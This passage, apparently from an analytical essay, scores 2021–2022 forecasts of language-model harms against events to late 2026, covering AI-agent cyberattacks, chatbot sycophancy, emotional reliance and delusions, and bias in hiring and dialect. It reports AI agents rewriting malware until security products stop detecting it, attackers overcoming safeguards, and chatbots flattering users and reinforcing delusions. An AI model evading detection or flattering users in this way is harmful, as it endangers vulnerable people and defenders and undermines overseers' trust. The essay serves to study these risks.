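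The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of this increase. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, all from one company. The score includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so it tends to rank attackers who delegate more to AI as more dangerous. The finding about agents would be stronger if it were based on victims' losses.

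The forecast about changing malware came true in a slightly different form. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The operation's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote and retested it until it passed. Polymorphic malware changes itself, whereas here a separate agent did the rewriting. The effect on defenders is similar, because they can no longer assume that recognising a program once will keep it out for long.

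Anthropic considers AI more dangerous when attackers use it throughout an attack than when they use it to write code that exploits flaws. In another case, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all of the work. These are some of the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of what attackers usually do with it.

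### The rise of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using agent programs that security professionals had designed to test defences (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). They combined them with cheap, freely downloadable models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The results ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

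Attackers can give AI agents very simple instructions. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that one attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, which took it 90 minutes.

Criminals have used one of these programs since at least August, according to an FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI warned that the program allowed people with little technical skill to attack several organisations at once, and that some attackers had gained high-level access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

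On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about attacks on critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

Neither "marked" nor "numerous" is a number. The best public figures come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the number of reports involving unauthorised access:

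| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in early October was about 15 times the previous year's average. The number of attacks may have risen less, because one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many customers to file reports. The figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, and the article says only that AI is thought to have helped with many of them.

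A few large break-ins could explain much of the October jump, but they explain the steady rise that began in July less convincingly. The timing of the increase fits the British and American warnings, so AI probably caused at least part of it, though nobody has shown how much.

### Old weaknesses and new patches

The attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. The NCSC found nothing new among these weaknesses and thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also observed that the agent programs gave a typical attacker no new abilities, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

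Attacks can still multiply if they become cheaper. Suppose an attack costs c, has a probability p of succeeding and would bring in v if it did. A criminal who cares only about money will try it if

p × v > c

If a small firm's data is worth $5,000 to a criminal and one attempt in 50 succeeds, an attempt brings in $100 on average. The criminal would lose money if each attempt took $300 of a skilled person's time, but would profit if it took only $10 of computing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how firms once too small to be worth attacking can become targets without any change in their defences. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection may have been harmless for years only because nobody had looked for it.

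This helps reconcile the NCSC's view with Anthropic's claim that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. A tool that offers professionals nothing new can still help beginners a great deal, and it can save both groups time.

The NCSC's point about good practice is useful as advice but less reassuring as a forecast, because organisations have had similar advice for decades and many have not followed it. Attackers can download an AI agent in an afternoon, but most organisations will need longer than that to replace old systems.

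Defenders also use AI to find weaknesses. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. However, Johnson notes that the rush to install fixes appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States.

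Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI may depend on the period. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automatic defences are not yet reliable. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears away the brush. The attacks would have a similar benefit only if organisations replaced their weakest systems instead of repairing them after each attack.

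The 2022 paper recommended limiting access to models and monitoring their use, and predicted that malicious use would spread as access widened. Later events support both points. Anthropic caught the Chinese group through monitoring, and found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, which have extra safeguards. But attackers, like propagandists, can switch to open models, and CrowdStrike's analyst said the safeguards on older ones were easy to overcome.

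### How the verdict depends on its date

The table shows how someone might reasonably have scored the malware forecast at three different times. The answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the harm occurred? | Only in minor ways | Yes, in a few documented campaigns | Yes, in many countries and industries |
| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Largely: models helped people write code | Partly: an agent ran the most serious known campaign | Partly: agents had become common |
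| Was its weight right? | About right, perhaps too high | Probably too low | Too low |

Attacks take time to discover, report and count, so any assessment reflects the situation some weeks or months earlier. On 3 November 2026 Martin reported that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise that had begun in September.

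A list of risks with no deadline tends to look more accurate the later it is scored, because the number of risks that have occurred can only grow. Weidinger and colleagues would have looked wrong if they had written "by the end of 2024". The NCSC set a deadline of January 2026. It was right that AI would mainly improve existing methods, but the clearest rise in attacks came about eight months after the deadline.

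The judgement about weight could change in either direction. If organisations fix most of their old weaknesses by 2028, the autumn of 2026 may look like a brief surge, and a short entry may seem adequate again. The attacks could also get worse. The agents are easy to notice now because they try so many things so quickly, but the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. On 1 December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

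Someone scoring the forecasts in 2024 could have guarded against this problem by asking what was preventing the harm. One obstacle was that models still needed a person to correct their work and tell them what to do next. Weidinger and colleagues had expected models to need less correction over time, and coding tools were already improving quickly. That was a good reason to treat the lack of serious attacks as temporary, and for companies not to cut their security budgets.

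### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions, as help with writing malicious code. They did not name agents that carry out attacks, which they may have considered too distant to include. |
| How did they label it? | Anticipated, in both versions. |
| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes, though nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without AI. |
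| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Partly. Criminals used models to write malware and to rewrite it when security software caught it. The most serious attacks depended more on agents that carried out many steps with ordinary tools. |
| Was its weight right? | Under-weighted, although the same judgement would have been hard to defend in 2024. |

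## Emotional reliance on chatbots

A lonely or distressed person can come to harm by relying emotionally on a chatbot designed to be good company, even if nobody intended it. This differs from fraud, propaganda and hacking, which all begin with someone who means to do harm. Weidinger and colleagues anticipated some of this risk in 2021, when few people had spent months talking to a capable language model.

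### What forecasters expected

Much of the concern in the 2021–2022 forecasts was about anthropomorphism, or treating something that isn't human as if it were. The forecasters thought users might credit a fluent chatbot with empathy and sound reasoning, and then trust it too much. Users could do this without being fooled, since people in earlier experiments had responded socially to human-like chatbots they knew were machines.

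Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to confide in chatbots, partly because a machine won't judge them. They worried that companies would use what people revealed for surveillance or to make addictive products. They thought chatbots might encourage excessive use, as video recommendation systems can, if developers optimised them for similar measures.

Suicide also comes up elsewhere in the 2021 report. Under the risks of true information, the report gives the example of a user who asks how to kill themselves, and a model that answers truthfully instead of suggesting a helpline. The GPT-3 chatbot that endorsed an invented patient's suicide appears under bad medical advice, and the chatbot that poses as a therapist appears under overreliance. The report therefore contains most of the elements of the later court cases, but it never describes them together in one long relationship, where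 a user confides in a chatbot, comes to depend on it and gets dangerous replies.

The 2022 paper's exclusion of psychotherapy chatbots does not cover ChatGPT, a general conversational agent. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers companion apps, though Weidinger and colleagues did mention "companionship tools" as a likely use of language models. As one remedy, they suggested filtering out replies in which a chatbot refers to itself. Companion apps instead gave their chatbots names and personalities.

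*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), written mainly by researchers at Facebook and Heriot-Watt University, came closer to what happened. It described a "yea-sayer effect", in which a chatbot goes along with a harmful statement, and an "impostor effect", in which it gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. It warned that a chatbot might agree with a user who talked of self-harm, and noted that people are unusually open with chatbots about their mental health.

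They also imagined a companion chatbot that left its user less interested in other people and less tolerant of their limited time and patience. They asked whether society should regulate such a system like a drug if it always told people what they most wanted to hear.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI let people talk to chatbot characters, most of them created by other users. Garcia alleged that her son's intimate conversations with these characters had led to his death (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). She said the chatbot had presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist (LegalReader, *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother*, 2026). Its alleged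 presentation as a psychotherapist closely resembles the DeepMind team's invented exchange.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, was also a defendant. The two companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The settlement did not determine whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026.

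The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT began as a homework aid, became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT told Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he got around its safeguards.

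Both accounts could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous information in another. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Single-question tests would not detect this problem.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle *Raine v. OpenAI* together with about a dozen similar cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Most of the cases involve adults, although coverage has concentrated on teenagers. Lawyers described eight of the cases when they asked for coordination. Five of the eight involved the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports.

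The coordinated cases have moved slowly. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Cases involving four more people followed in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and the lawyers expect these to join the rest.

### How training on approval produces flattery

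Many of the plaintiffs say a chatbot agreed with them, or with a relative, when it should have objected. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It can arise from the way developers turn a program that predicts text into a helpful assistant.

People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

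P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

earlier probability × e^(r / β)

where a small β allows a large change in behaviour.

Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so e^(r_A − r_B) = 1.5. If the chatbot gave the two answers equally often before training and β is 0.1, the flattering answer becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the honest one. The chatbot then gives the flattering answer 98% of the time, even though 40% of the people who compared the two preferred the honest one. Training can therefore turn a mild human preference for flattery into near-constant flattery, although these numbers are invented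 and real developers also reward accuracy.

People often prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied a large set of human comparisons of model answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

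In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update early had liked it.

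### Did anyone foresee this mechanism?

Weidinger and colleagues foresaw much of the outcome but not that it would come about this way. They cited the yea-sayer effect from the paper by Dinan and colleagues, but only in connection with chatbots that agree with stereotypes. They also noted that false information can make people more confident in beliefs they already hold without good evidence, but they connected this to political polarisation, not private delusion. Their comparison with video recommendations comes closest to the mechanism, because developers optimise those systems for what users respond to.

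The omission is understandable in 2021. The forecasts based their account of risk on a model that imitates its training text, and no widely used chatbot had yet been trained on human ratings. The omission is harder to excuse in the 2022 paper, because OpenAI had announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, in January of that year.

Dinan and colleagues identified more of the problem. They observed that researchers often judged chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and that these measures didn't directly account for safety. But they explained yea-saying, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, mainly as a failure of understanding. They recommended that chatbots learn to recognise dangerous situations and respond appropriately, for example by consulting a human expert. This would help a user who speaks openly of suicide more than one who mistakenly announces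 a breakthrough in physics, because the second user's message doesn't sound like an emergency.

A 2021 essay from a different literature did describe the mechanism. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used "sycophants" for models that learn to seek human approval at the expense of what people really want. Cotra was thinking mostly of powerful future systems that might hide bad news from their supervisors. Someone who had read that essay alongside the paper by Dinan and colleagues could have made a good forecast of what happened in 2025.

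### Delusions

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suspected that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality, because talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows that no person is there. He called this forecast guesswork at the time, but by 2025 he had received many accounts from users and their families that seemed to fit.

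Some lawsuits also claim that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, and another alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

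Doctors have since described cases in more detail and with less at stake. In 2025 psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and told her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped the drugs and continued to use chatbots heavily.

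The woman took prescription stimulants before both episodes and had slept very little before the first. Either can contribute to psychosis. Without these other possible causes, her relapse after renewed chatbot use would be fairly good evidence of a causal link. The logs show that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without it.

Østergaard and two colleagues later searched the records of almost 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found 38 patients, fewer than one in 1,000, whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often stronger delusions. However, staff could record only what they had asked about or what patients had volunteered. Some patients had also used chatbots in helpful ways, such as for company.

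Sceptics point out that people with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, including radio and television, and those delusions may be no less harmful than ones about chatbots. But unlike a radio or television, a sycophantic chatbot can answer a person's questions about a delusion, confirming it and adding details. This is a good reason to think that chatbots make some existing delusions worse. It remains unsettled whether they also cause psychosis in people who would not otherwise have developed it.

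### A million people a week

Few cases of overreliance reach the public incident databases, but OpenAI can see far more. In October 2025 it published estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column shows how many people that would be, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
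|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These people showed signs of trouble in conversations with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT did not necessarily cause it. The figures are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could alter the numbers considerably.

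Any group as large as ChatGPT's 800 million users includes many people who are seriously ill. A 2019 review of international studies found that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 4,000 ChatGPT users would develop one every week even if the product had no effect. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 a year, which would mean about 72,000 deaths a year among the same number of users. Lawyers and journalists could therefore find hundreds of such cases, with chat logs, even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they contributed to.

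The same arithmetic also makes real harm hard to detect. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but nobody could detect that increase, or a decrease of the same size, in national statistics.

Better evidence would require comparing similar people who used different chatbots. Developers often give random groups of users different versions of a model, so they could check whether signs of distress become more common in the group with the more agreeable version. OpenAI has instead reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but the test measured the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users.

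### Loneliness, dependence and comfort

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported the largest experiment on chatbots and loneliness, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended), making nine groups.

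Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot. Newspapers concentrated on this result, but it is the weakest part of the study, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier.

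The results of the randomized comparisons were more mixed. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed to help at first compared with text, but lost this advantage among heavy users. The most human-sounding version did no clear harm, which suggests that anthropomorphism was not the main danger.

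A related analysis of real ChatGPT conversations found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group of users. Some of these users become strongly attached to the chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Other studies have found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, at least for a short time. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from killing themselves. Nobody can verify those accounts, but the claims in lawsuits are hard to verify too, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other.

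The best clinical result comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In a trial with 210 adults, published in 2025, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression, far more than among those on the waiting list. But clinicians had helped to write Therabot's training material, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. The trial shows that a language model can help people with depression under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about general chatbots used without monitoring.

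Dinan and colleagues anticipated that ethical theories would reach different conclusions about a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. Nobody yet knows how many people these chatbots have comforted or harmed.

### What regulators did

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and remind known minors of this at least every three hours.

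The reminders may achieve little. As Weidinger and colleagues pointed out, people respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, and many of those who mourned GPT-4o knew it was one. The procedure for suicidal users addresses a better-documented danger, but it might not detect delusions.

Eight American states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of calling harmful products safe. They also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

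OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update suggests a careless choice of reward rather than a plan to create dependence. The states could reply that a company that keeps rewarding what users like after learning the effects has chosen those effects. The difference between carelessness and intent hardly matters to a user in crisis, but it matters for prevention, because a developer that doesn't want to manipulate anyone can still produce a sycophantic model and will find out only by testing for it.

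### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | Dependence and misplaced trust | Suicide and self-harm | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions. | Yes, in the 2021 report, in scattered examples. | No. They missed it. |
| How did they label it? | Anticipated. | Anticipated for truthful answers about methods, observed for bad medical advice. | No label. |
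| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes, for some users, though nobody knows how many. | Chatbots gave dangerous replies to people who later died, according to the lawsuits. Whether they caused the deaths is unresolved. | Yes. Chat logs show a chatbot reinforcing a delusion. Whether chatbots can cause psychosis is unresolved. |
| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Largely. People confided in chatbots and became attached while knowing that they were machines. | Partly. They did not describe long relationships or safeguards that weaken over time. | Not applicable. |
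| Was its weight right? | Under-weighted. The 2022 paper only outlined it. | Under-weighted. | Not applicable, since they gave it no weight. |

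## Bias, toxic language and unequal performance

In both versions of their list, Weidinger and colleagues put discrimination and toxic language first and discussed them at length. They labelled all four risks in this area "observed".

### The forecast: models repeat what they read

Weidinger and colleagues expected models to learn stereotypes and abusive language from their training text, and to work worse for people whose language or dialect rarely appears in it.

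The forecasters had plenty of evidence of these problems. When researchers had GPT-3 complete analogies, it linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. Its stories more often connected women with family and looks. The 2022 paper added that DeepMind's model, Gopher, would readily produce toxic statements, and that leading models worked best in English or Mandarin Chinese.

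Weidinger and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm. Representational harm means stereotyping or demeaning a group, as GPT-3's analogies did. Allocational harm means unfairly denying people something, such as a job or a loan. Their example was a program that reads CVs and recommends fewer people from groups that employers have long discriminated against. Such a program denies someone a job only if an employer acts on its recommendations, whereas a slur can do harm as soon as a model produces it.

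Nearly all the evidence about language models concerned representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) reviewed 17 tests of language models and found none that directly measured allocational harm. The evidence therefore supported the "observed" label much better for offensive text than for unfair decisions. Ten of the paper's 12 authors had also worked on DeepMind's list.

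The forecast also had a condition attached. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that unfair bias was set to recur "unless corrective action is taken".

### How chatbots became polite

To reduce toxic language, developers trained models on examples of acceptable replies, rewarded replies that people had rated as helpful and harmless, and added filters to catch some of the toxic output that remained.

Early gains in reducing toxic language were modest. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for abusive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

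Meta got much stronger results in 2023 with its Llama 2 models, which it tested before and after training them as chatbots. On a set of prompts about minority groups, the largest model gave toxic replies about 25% of the time before this training and 0.01% afterwards. Both versions started from the same initial training text, so the improvement came from the chatbot training.

*Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for such material. This harm to the workers was outside the scope of DeepMind's list.

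Weidinger and colleagues had also warned that toxicity filters often misclassify African American English as toxic. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes how filters remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect from training data. African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 X's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, apologised four days later and blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. Under those instructions, Grok was not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so an extremist post could get an extremist reply.

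xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. The company had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its account, since the behaviour followed a change in instructions and ended after xAI removed them. Abusive training text was still necessary, because a model can't imitate extremists it has never read. But rival chatbots had learned from similar text and did not behave this way.

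In this case, the developer's own product choices led the model to produce toxic language, whereas Weidinger and colleagues had described such language mainly as something developers fail to remove. Testing the new instructions before using them would have helped more than cleaning the training text.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Stereotypes were harder to remove than insults. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models with short texts in either African American English or standard American English. Many of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, and none mentioned race. The researchers asked the models what each writer was like and what job would suit that person.

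The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they also chose the death penalty significantly more often for defendants who used the dialect. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive. Training on human feedback had taught these models to avoid open prejudice but had not removed their prejudice against speakers of the dialect.

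*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found the same pattern in 19 newer models, including GPT-5. All 19 were less likely to call a writer hireable if the text was in African American English, by an average of 30 percentage points. When a name signalled race instead, all 19 favoured Black people, by an average of 3 points.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to check. Anyone can swap the name on a CV and compare the model's answers, but testing for dialect bias takes more work. Training may also contribute to dialect bias, as *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that reward models often disfavour African American English.

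These results don't show how many people were turned down for a job. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of short introductions in this part of the hiring test, and many people who speak the dialect would write a job application in standard English. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that the prejudice extends to Nigerian varieties of English in judgements about housing. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) leaves the effect on real decisions to future research.

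### Hiring tests with unexpected results

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The task was to decide whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier experiment with real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, although GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or sex.

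Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before the supposed reversal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The direction of bias seems to depend on the CVs and the wording of the question as well as the model. It varied between models in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025).

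A model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs. Most of the models still offered women lower pay, though the average gap was under three cents in the dollar.

Weidinger and colleagues expected CV software to favour the groups that employers already favoured. The tests with dialect and pay largely support this forecast, but most of the recent tests with names show the opposite bias. Rejecting someone for having a White or male name is still discrimination, and a developer that checks only for the expected bias could miss it.

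### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known lawsuit about AI in real hiring decisions concerns Workday, whose software helps employers handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's tools without success, with some rejections coming within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

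The plaintiffs claim that Workday trained its tools on information about employers' existing staff, which could lead the tools to repeat past preferences in hiring, much as the 2021 forecast described. Workday disputes this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and don't use race, age or disability.

The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice hurts one group more than others. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring such claims (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). Workday then failed to get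 permission for an immediate appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The judge will hear arguments in March 2027 on whether the applicants can continue as a group.

No court has decided whether the tools discriminated. The tools compare CVs with job descriptions, which older kinds of software can also do, so even if Mobley wins, the case might show little about language models.

Two other cases also did not involve language models. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. In 2024 SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its tenant scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. It is hard to find well-documented cases in which someone lost out on a job or a loan because a language model discriminated against them by race or sex.

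### Why victims seldom know

One explanation for the lack of cases is that rejected applicants can't see how the software treated anyone else. Suppose a tool passes 10% of White applicants and 8% of equally qualified Black applicants. A Black applicant who applies for 100 jobs should expect eight interviews instead of ten, but luck alone often produces a difference that large. A study would need about 3,200 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

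An employer or software company might have records on that many people, but the records may lack the necessary details. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This may help Workday's defence, but it also suggests that applicants can't tell whether AI has screened them.

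New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audits. The law leaves employers considerable freedom to decide whether it covers their tools.

Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2022 that opaque models would make it harder for victims to seek redress. That looks correct, so the small number of proven cases is poor evidence that discrimination is rare, though it isn't evidence that discrimination is common either.

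### Languages other than English

Models have improved greatly in languages other than English but still perform better in some than in others. In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam translated into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 62% in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. But in 24 of the 26 languages, including Swahili, it scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had in English.

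In August 2025, GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba on a similar exam. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. But these exams cover only a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and they test choosing the right answer, which is easier than writing well.

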